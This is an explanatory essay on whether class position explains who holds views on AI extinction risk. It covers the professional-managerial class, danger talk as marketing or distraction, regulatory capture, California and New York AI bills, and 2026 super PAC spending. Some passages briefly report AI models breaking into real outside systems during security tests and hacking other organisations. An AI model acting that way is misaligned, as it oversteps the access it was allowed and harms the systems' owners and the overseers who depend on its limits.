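# Class-position explanations of who holds AI risk views

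## What a class-position explanation claims

A class-position explanation accounts for people's views by their place in the economy, through what they stand to gain, lose or fear. Critics have applied such explanations to the catastrophic-risk view, the belief that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity and that preventing this should be a priority. Some unusually powerful people hold this view. In 2023 the chief executives of the major AI companies joined hundreds of researchers, investors and academics in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX urged a slowdown in the technology their own companies build.

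Critics on the left and right who distrust warnings about AI risk ask who gains from them. On the left, Natasha Lennard writes in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way to not address" the known harms of AI. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, who holds shares in Anthropic, said of the regulatory campaigns around Anthropic and OpenAI that "we don’t want an oligopoly that controls all of our policy" (quoted in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*, 2026).

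Lennard and Lonsdale suspect some of the same people but agree on little else. Lennard thinks the warnings draw attention away from data centres and military AI just as opposition to the industry is growing. Lonsdale objects that people close to the two companies fund outside groups that campaign for stronger regulation, which could help a few firms shape the rules for the whole industry (Brock 2026, *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy*). Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Other critics focus instead on the engineers, academics and journalists who take the warnings seriously, and attribute their worry to fear for their own standing.

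### Class, capital and professionals

In these explanations, a class is a group of people with a common relation to the way a society produces things and shares them out. This is a more demanding sense than the everyday one, which is roughly income and manners. Classical Marxism had two main classes, the owners of capital and the workers they employ, plus a shrinking remainder of shopkeepers, independent farmers and craftsmen. Engineers, teachers and middle managers fit this scheme badly because they live on a salary, as factory workers live on a wage, but spend their days supervising, designing or instructing.

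Barbara and John Ehrenreich (1977), in *The professional-managerial class*, proposed that "salaried mental workers who do not own the means of production" form a class of their own, the professional-managerial class or PMC. In their account, its main function is to reproduce capitalist culture and class relations, which means keeping the arrangement of owners and workers going. Teachers do this fairly openly, while engineers do it by designing production so that skilled workers lose control of it. *The New Left*, a second essay from the same year, lists scientists, engineers, teachers, social workers, writers, accountants and lower and middle managers as members. People who argue about AI mostly drop the theory of reproduction and keep the description of the class as salaried, credentialed workers who own little capital but direct or design the work of others.

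Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich estimated that 20 to 25 per cent of Americans, some fifty million people, belonged to the professional-managerial class (PMC) in the 1970s, an estimate they called very crude. They put 65 to 70 per cent in the working class, 8 to 10 per cent in the old middle class of the self-employed, and 1 to 2 per cent in the ruling class.

Technology capital, meaning the owners, investors and executives of technology companies, falls in or near that top group. The essay counts people who own much of a corporation's stock and have direct power over it as part of the ruling class, even if they draw a salary as chief executives. It also includes the top officials of large foundations. So when a large foundation funds research on AI risk, its head and the researcher who receives the grant belong to different classes, and an explanation that fits one may not fit the other.

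The essay admits that class borders are fuzzy. Its example is the registered nurse, who may do menial bedside work or supervise hundreds of people, and so cannot be classified by job title alone. Classification is also difficult in the AI industry, where salaried researchers often own shares. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo was a professional by occupation, but he also had a financial stake in technology capital and acted against it.

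Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich define a class by a shared social life as well as a shared economic position, and they count education, kinship, work habits and beliefs as part of that social life. But if shared beliefs help make a group a class, it is circular to explain those beliefs by class. Anyone explaining a belief by class therefore has to define the position first, by ownership, occupation or schooling, and only then look at what people in it believe.

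Professionals have particular reason to be anxious because nobody inherits a professional post. A company chairman's son can expect to be at least wealthy more or less by growing up, whereas a research scientist's son has to earn his father's standing through school, college and credentials. The 1977 essay traces much of the class's private life to this worry. The worry did not fade. *Death of a Yuppie Dream*, which Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich wrote after the Occupy Wall Street protests, begins with a new icon of American life, the recent graduate with tens of thousands of dollars of debt and no proper job.

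Professionals also have an interest in reform. During the Progressive Era, around 1890 to 1920, child-labour and compulsory-schooling laws created jobs for truant officers, teachers and inspectors, and new federal agencies offered thousands more. Edward A. Ross, a prominent professor, wrote in 1907 that the public had no choice but to "turn over the defense of society to professionals". New AI rules would similarly need auditors, evaluators and policy staff. The fact that professionals benefited does not make the reforms a sham. Capitalists fought hard against the ones that threatened them, and Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich call the growth of public schooling and public health in those years progressive, though they also describe it as an intrusion into working-class life.

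According to Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich, members of the professional-managerial class (PMC) often combine hostility toward capitalists with elitism toward workers. Someone who distrusts the owners of AI companies and would rather leave decisions about AI to experts than to voters fits that description closely.

### The older root

The general idea that class shapes belief goes back at least to *The German Ideology*, which Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 and 1846 but which was not published in full until 1932. Its best-known line on the subject is "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas". Marx and Engels argue that a class that controls material production also controls what they call mental production, the making and distribution of ideas, so people who lack the means of mental production are mostly subject to that class's ideas. Today those means would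 include media companies, online platforms and research budgets.

Marx and Engels's theory does not require anyone to lie, though people who quote them often do so to accuse somebody of lying. They traced the illusions of lawyers and politicians to their jobs and to the division of labour, and a person can hold such an illusion in good faith. They also argued that every rising class has to present its own interest as everybody's interest, and that this claim is partly true at first because the rising class does share interests with others. An AI executive who declares that safety serves all of humanity could be doing what the theory predicts and still be partly right.

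In another passage, Marx and Engels divided the ruling class into thinkers, who produce its ideas, and active members, who have less time for them. The two parts may become hostile to each other, but the hostility ends once something endangers the class as a whole. Lonsdale attacks the policies of a company that he says he is proud to invest in, which is at least a quarrel within technology capital. But a theory that allows for both agreement and quarrels among owners is hard to prove wrong.

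### Four steps

A complete explanation of this type has four steps, and a critic who leaves one out has a suspicion and no explanation.

1. A position. Certain people occupy a definite place in the economy, for example as shareholders in an AI company or as salaried writers and programmers.
2. A stake or anxiety. That place gives them something to gain or lose: sales, protection from rivals, a career, a rank that they hope to pass on to their children.
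3. A belief that follows. The stake makes them more likely than other people to believe that AI threatens humanity, or at any rate to keep believing it once they do.
4. A route. The belief travels from them to others, through the press, paid advocacy, teaching or research grants.

Most of the difficulty is in linking a person's stake to a belief, because the same stake can push a person in several directions. The owner of an AI company wants customers, investors, light regulation and weak competitors, and a warning of extinction may help with some of these and hurt with others. Lennard is suspicious of the warnings but notes that AI stocks fell in the days when the executives were issuing them. A programmer who fears for his job might come to fear extinction, or he might join a union or learn to sell AI tools.

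People also sometimes act against the interests of their class. The 1977 essays describe how Black community groups in the late 1960s demanded control of the local schools and agencies that employed white professionals. Most white student radicals sided with the community groups, although many of them were headed for such jobs. Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich therefore treat class as an abstraction that works best for society as a whole, and warn that it stops being useful when people want it "to explain or predict infallibly" what each individual thinks.

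One way to test the link is to compare dates. Alexander points out that Amodei took part in a long debate on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. His shares in Anthropic therefore cannot have caused his belief in those dangers. They could still affect how loudly he voices it now, and his company certainly affects who listens. The date is also not evidence against an explanation based on professional anxiety, since people have degrees and career worries long before they start companies.

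A class-position explanation needs separate evidence for the route from class position to belief, because critics on each side can make similar claims about the other. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying the charge that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, but grants that well-funded groups do promote the message about AI risk. Money behind a message is therefore weak evidence on its own. The explanation must also account for why warnings mean something to people who have nothing to sell, a point that Blix and Glimmer (2025) raise against the purely cynical reading in *Why We Fear AI*.

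### Holding, funding and benefiting

In arguments about AI risk, critics regularly conflate the claims that a certain class holds a view, that a certain class produces and funds it, and that a certain class benefits from it.

To find out who holds a view, one needs surveys with crosstabs (results split by subgroup, such as income band or party). The wording of the survey matters, because concern about AI includes worry about jobs, privacy or misinformation and is far broader than the catastrophic-risk view. To find out who produces and funds a view, one needs grant records, lobbying disclosures, payrolls and the names on the publications. To find out who benefits, one needs to estimate consequences, such as what a proposed rule would cost a large firm and a small one, or how a warning affected sales and share prices.

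None of these claims can substitute for another. A firm may gain from a fear that arose elsewhere, just as a glazier benefits from a hailstorm without causing it. Alexander answers the corporate-plot story partly with a survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in 2024. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. That is good evidence that the view extends well beyond company payrolls, and strong evidence against any claim that only people with shares in AI firms believe it. The survey has no bearing on Lonsdale's complaint that AI firms pay for campaigns, and that complaint does not explain why an unaffiliated academic would be worried.

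The causes of a person's belief are separate from the evidence for it, so the origin of a belief does not decide whether it is true. A man who sells fire alarms may be right that a building is burning. His motive is a reason to check his warning more carefully, but only evidence about the building can settle whether he is right. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused AI risk experts of being paid to alarm people, but he conceded that attacking motives is not enough.

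A writer can analyze AI in terms of class and still believe it is dangerous. *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, treats AI hype as a structural part of an American economy in which venture capital dominates the technology industry. Less than a year later, Jacobin ran *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which describes job losses and security dangers from AI as major threats and argues that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

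### What each account predicts

Class-position explanations become testable once they rule out some possible findings. The table compares two of them with a rival account, in which worry about AI is a general public mood that depends little on class.

| Account | Prediction | Where to look | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional anxiety | Concern rises with education and with white-collar work | Survey crosstabs by education and occupation | Equal or greater concern among people without degrees or in manual jobs |
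| Capital interest | Owners promote the worry and the rules | Lobbying records, grants, public statements | Owners mostly fund the opposition to both |
| General public | Concern differs little by class | The same crosstabs, plus income | Large and consistent gaps between classes |

If graduates worry more about AI, status anxiety is one possible reason, but they may also follow the news more closely or have jobs that AI can already partly do. Occupational exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or already does, and fear that rises with it might be accurate. Ehrenreich and Ehrenreich also described a split within the PMC, with managers and engineers on one side and the liberal arts and service professions on the other. Only the latter stayed antagonistic to capital, so an average for all graduates could hide opposite movements in the two groups. Groups can also differ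 in salience, which is how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues. Two groups can report equal worry while only one of them would change a vote over it.

The capital-interest account has a different weakness, because it can fit opposite views. Altman and Amodei warn of catastrophe, Lonsdale and Andreessen attack the warnings, and all four belong to technology capital. If a critic attributes all these statements to the interests of capital, no such statement could disprove the account. To make it testable, the critic has to name the owners who gain, presumably the few largest AI developers, and then check whether those firms fund the warnings and lobby for strict rules while smaller rivals and their investors do the opposite.

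## Danger talk as marketing and as distraction

Critics who trace AI warnings to technology capital usually name three ways that owners benefit from them. Strict safety rules might keep smaller rivals out of the market, a claim that depends on evidence from lobbying records. Warnings might also advertise the product's power or distract from harms it already causes. The last two claims depend on how investors, voters and officials react to being told that AI could kill everyone, and pollsters and researchers have measured some of those reactions.

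### Danger as an advertisement

An AI system that could wipe out humanity would have to be extraordinarily capable, and AI companies sell capability. The Nation made this argument in 2023, in response to the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman and other executives had signed. Crediting the columnist Brian Merchant, it called the turn toward existential threats "a marketing strategy", and it accused the industry of trying to stir up interest in its products, dictate the terms of regulation and protect the leading firms. Its best evidence was that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the bloc went ahead with regulation. That threat fits poorly with a belief that the technology might cause human extinction, though a person can fear a technology and still dislike a particular law.

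Blix and Glimmer explain danger talk as marketing to investors and governments. At a venture capital conference in 2023, Altman described a best case so good that he found it hard to imagine and a bad case of "lights out for all of us". Investors who heard him learned that OpenAI hoped to build a tool better than people at most paid work. Governments are customers too, and destructive power is the selling point when they buy weapons. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, calls AI an existential risk. He also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and has funded or sat on the boards of AI start-ups, several of which sell the drones, targeting and surveillance systems that his commission wanted the government to buy.

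Blix and Glimmer nonetheless argue that marketing doesn't fully explain the warnings, because they also affect people with nothing to sell. Their own explanation is that people in different classes fear different things about AI.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan connects the warnings to share valuations. AI companies have yet to show a steady route to profitability, but investors who think they are funding "humanity's last invention" may stop caring about ordinary business measures. The essay treats Anthropic's reputation for caution as part of the same pitch, a way to raise billions by promising to build a dangerous technology safely.

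The argument came back in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. Serazio counts the warnings as part of the sale, "intentional or not", because they suggest that if AI can end civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails".

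Conceding that the warnings may be sincere makes the marketing argument more plausible but narrower. If sincere warnings sell as well as cynical ones, the argument no longer depends on motives, only on whether the warnings bring in money.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between risk warnings and AI funding and found no evidence of one. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, during a period of loud warnings, but they think the success of ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper has a stake in the answer. But the order of events is easy to check, and it fits their explanation. AI stocks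 also fell during the September 2026 warnings, as Lennard noted, which doesn't support the marketing argument, although a few days of share prices are weak evidence.

### Attention drawn away from present harms

The distraction argument starts from people whom AI already affects. O'Sullivan argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from Amazon warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs and Palestinians whose neighbourhoods are targeted by automated weapons. The Nation adds stolen art, private surveillance, and companies that replace staff with algorithms and underpaid workers in the Global South. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (September 2026) that public debate had returned to existential risk while militaries were already using AI systems to kill people.

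In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp offer one explanation of why a company would prefer to talk about the distant danger. Either superintelligent AI stays under control and profits continue, or it escapes control and profits no longer matter because everyone is dead. Neither possibility costs a company anything in the near term, whereas a ban on some kinds of workplace surveillance would cost it customers this year.

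The argument is neat only because it leaves out intermediate cases, such as a disaster that could kill thousands of people but leave the courts, regulators and shareholders in place. Anthropic describes that possibility to investors in the prospectus it published in October 2026 ahead of its stock market listing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

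The argument also assumes that the supply of attention is fixed, so time spent worrying about extinction leaves less for discrimination. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, since reading about a large danger may make a person more alert to smaller ones. An experiment can test whether this happens in individuals.

### What the survey experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They used the survey platform Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

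Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read none. One group read only about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, another about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and the third about benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but otherwise sound alike.

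Everyone then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. The researchers later decided that this question mixed up probability with severity, so the May experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The June experiment asked all three questions. The table shows the change in average rating among people who had read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

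| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 69 preregistered hypotheses. With that many, a few will look significant by luck.

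Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. Only the May result for impact looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not reappear in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement. The June sample was entirely American, though, so a small effect among Britons remains possible.

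In June, respondents rated immediate harms clearly higher than existential ones for capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read, and rated the two about equally for impact. Five headlines are unlikely to distract people who worry more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, using message tests with 1,063 respondents. They concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas campaigns built on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation.

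### From one reader to a newsroom or a legislature

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured people's answers shortly after they read a few texts, and could not measure the effect of three years of front-page coverage. Because the control group had also lived through the extinction coverage of 2023, the comparison shows the effect of five more headlines, not of the whole debate.

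Survey respondents also don't have to rate one risk lower to rate another highly. Someone can give extinction an 8 and discrimination a 9, but an editor has one front page and a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days. Critics such as O'Sullivan are mostly talking about editors and committees. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. The Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

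To test whether warnings about extreme AI risk distract from present harms, somebody would have to compare the number of hearings, bills, grants and news stories before and after the warnings. The evidence so far is thinner. O'Sullivan points to President Biden's executive order on AI, which mentioned labour and discrimination but reserved its strongest obligations for very large models, and to the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, whose mandate centred on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues read the same order as evidence against distraction, because it addressed bias, fraud and job displacement. They add that Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew in the same period.

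People with a thesis chose these few cases, and a legislature that passes a deepfake bill may still have spent most of its AI hours on something else. Müller and Spielkamp describe one way that could happen. In 2022 a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's year-long series of AI forums. This shows that the fellow had access to Heinrich, but we don't know what the senators would have discussed without the fellow, and i-frame evidence from surveys of individuals can't answer that.

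### What companies lose when people believe them

A company that advertises its technology as dangerous cannot choose who hears it. Investors may conclude that the technology is powerful, while voters, business customers and regulators may conclude only that it is dangerous. The marketing argument therefore holds only if the company gains more than it loses, and the losses are easier to document.

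The AI industry has a poor reputation. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with different wordings, and in each one more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) describes, nearly three in four said technology firms were doing too little to prevent harm, and more than half thought slowing AI down would be good. According to Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026), Americans dislike AI companies and their leaders and think they have too much influence over lawmakers. British opinion is milder, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards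 AI companies compare to other industries?* Most Britons view AI firms negatively, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

None of this proves that the warnings turned people against AI, since people also dislike it because of jobs, data centres and surveillance. One poll points the other way. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 46 per cent viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably in early October, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month before. Amodei and Altman spent much of that month warning about their own products. A single monthly shift may be noise, but it doesn't fit well with the view that the warnings were reducing public goodwill towards the industry.

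Business customers have more specific reasons to leave. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists what rogue behaviour by AI agents could mean for an investor: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and damaged trust among corporate clients. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's own filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. They include an admission that four of Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the section is poor evidence that Anthropic uses talk of danger as a sales pitch. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little on the risks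 to everyone else.

A narrower version of the marketing argument is easier to reconcile with these drawbacks. A firm may gain by persuading buyers that AI is dangerous and that the firm is the careful supplier. The experts and analysts in the ABC News report suspected something like this in September, when both companies needed capital before going public. But the pitch works only while the firm looks careful, and both companies had disclosed in July that their models had hacked into other organisations.

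Regulators responded to those incidents. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and the company said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

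Danger talk does not explain all of this. The trade commission began its probe in the summer, before the September warnings, and President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". Investigators were responding to break-ins, which would have given them reason to act even if no executive had ever mentioned extinction. The talk can still weaken a company's legal position, because a company that has publicly said its product might be catastrophic will struggle to argue later that it could not have foreseen the harm.

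## Safety rules as protection for large companies

Owners could also gain from the laws that AI warnings lead to. Most laws cost some companies more than others, and a company that can easily afford to comply may welcome a rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

### How a safety rule can shut out rivals

The argument starts from fixed costs, which stay about the same however much a company sells. Suppose a new law makes every AI developer write a safety plan, pay an outside auditor and keep extra lawyers, at a total cost of $5 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $5 billion in sales, but 25 per cent for a start-up with $20 million. Start-ups facing that expense may sell themselves, move abroad or never open, and some of their customers then go to the large company.

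Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A large company comes out ahead only if the profit it gains from weakened rivals' customers exceeds its own compliance cost plus the profit it loses when the rule delays or blocks its products. An exemption for small firms cuts the gain to almost nothing, because those firms pay nothing to comply and stay in business. A power to stop dangerous releases increases the lost profit, which could be huge for a company whose sales depend on having the newest model. The argument is therefore strongest for a cheap rule that applies to everyone and weakest for a strict rule that applies only to the largest developers.

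In his 2023 essay for a16z, Andreessen made this argument using the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle introduced in 1983 to explain why restrictions on selling alcohol last. Baptists support the restrictions out of conviction, and bootleggers quietly support them because they remove legal competition. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporters and that the bootleggers usually get what they want, which is "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel". His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010. Its supporters wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are much larger now.

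Dodd-Frank is weaker evidence than Andreessen suggests, because the largest banks lobbied to weaken much of the act, even if they ended up gaining from it. In AI, his Bootleggers are first of all chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved vendors. He also counts some AI safety experts on salaries or grants, whose careers may depend on alarm about AI but who have no market to protect. He suspects that the Baptists who build or fund AI are moved by something closer to vanity, and that their warnings are a dramatic way to claim credit for important work. His advice for judging them is to "watch their actions, not their words", which is a fair test for companies that lobby.

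On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI "czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He blamed the company for a wave of state AI bills that he said was damaging start-ups. According to Lee (*Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, 2025), Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, described himself as "deeply afraid" of AI's trajectory. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

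Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial stake in it, so dismissing arguments on that basis would mean dismissing nearly all of them. Both accusers have such a stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures. Strict rules could lower the value of such investments. Anthropic's defenders have financial interests too. Reid Hoffman, whose support for the company Nolan (2025) described in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, co-founded LinkedIn, invested early in OpenAI and sits on Microsoft's board.

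### What companies did when bills came up

Three state bills put the capture argument to the test.

| Bill | Whom it covered | Supporters | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Models that cost over $100 million to train | The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union, Elon Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen's firm, the start-up incubator Y Combinator | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
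| SB 53, California | Developers of the largest models, with the main duties reserved for firms with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic, AI safety groups | Technology trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers, with a similar revenue threshold in the final version | AI safety groups; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Andreessen's firm and its political allies | Governor Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025 |

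SB 1047 was the strictest of the three. It would have required developers to test for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although on the simple capture argument the leading companies should have welcomed it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, then told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported the bill. Newsom objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which was almost the reverse of Andreessen's objection.

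The companies' behaviour makes sense in terms of F, D and G. A training-cost threshold of $100 million left nearly every start-up outside the law, so a large developer would have paid the costs without losing any small competitors. Critics of the bill had a better reply about open models. Meta and others publish models that start-ups can download and adapt for free, and SB 1047 could have made the original developer responsible for some of the harm that adapted versions caused. If Meta had stopped publishing, start-ups outside the law would still have lost a free input. But the companies that sell access to closed models would then have benefited, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, two of which opposed the bill.

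SB 53 requires less of developers. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill because, it said, the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, which means compliance would add almost no cost for Anthropic. Amodei replied to Sacks by pointing to the exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of the state's own rules, and warned about the burden on start-ups.

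In June 2025, Clark said that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk, four months before Sacks accused Clark's company of crushing start-ups. Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the bill, replied to Clark that it didn't apply to smaller companies.

Anthropic was lukewarm about the strictest bill, hesitant about the first draft of the RAISE Act, and enthusiastic about the bill that burdened it least. Self-interest would predict this pattern, but so would a sincere belief that governments should begin with modest rules.

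### The election money

In 2026 the dispute moved into the American midterm elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Two networks dominated the spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
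|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without them |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million, which may not go towards elections |
| Raised | About $75 million by the lead committee, $80.8 million by the network | Over $80 million by June 2026, by its own count |
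| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | At least $23 million |

Sources disagree on how much Leading the Future raised. NOTUS reported that the committee claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025 alone, including money raised by affiliated groups. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) gives $125 million as the network's total, citing federal filings. The table uses the lower figures from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, because they fit the committee's cash balances better. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future (2026) listed $39.3 million in hand on 1 January, $25.2 million in new money and $51.1 million in hand at the end of March. Koltai found that it had spent about $52 million by the eve of the election, and Stan reports that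 it finished with just over $20 million, for a total of roughly $75 million. The $125 million figure may include pledges, or gifts to an allied nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

Public First is harder to audit because its parent organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. At the end of June, Public First Action announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. If those numbers are right, the total passed $100 million, and more than half came from donors whose names are mostly not public. Koltai traced $24.3 million from the nonprofit to its three super PACs.

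Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had spent $18.49 million by 1 December. In July, Citation Needed's *Networks* had already counted $4.7 million spent for Republican candidates, which gives the minimum in the table. Named donors to Jobs and Democracy include Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, who gave $100,000, and Todor Markov, who gave $50,000 and whose listed employer is Meta's superintelligence lab.

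Anthropic (2026) said its gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. This restriction has only a limited effect, because a gift that covers an organisation's educational work frees other money for campaigns. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC side.

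The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The general-election candidate Leading the Future spent the most on, the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, lost in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, notes that Public First's side could claim a win in Colorado, where it had spent $600,000 against a sitting Republican. White concludes that the industry is split on how the government should regulate it.

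Owners have funded both sides of the dispute over AI regulation. Lonsdale, who holds shares in Anthropic, was among the donors that NOTUS listed for Leading the Future, which campaigns against policies Anthropic supports. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded a separate group that backed candidates who favour AI regulation.

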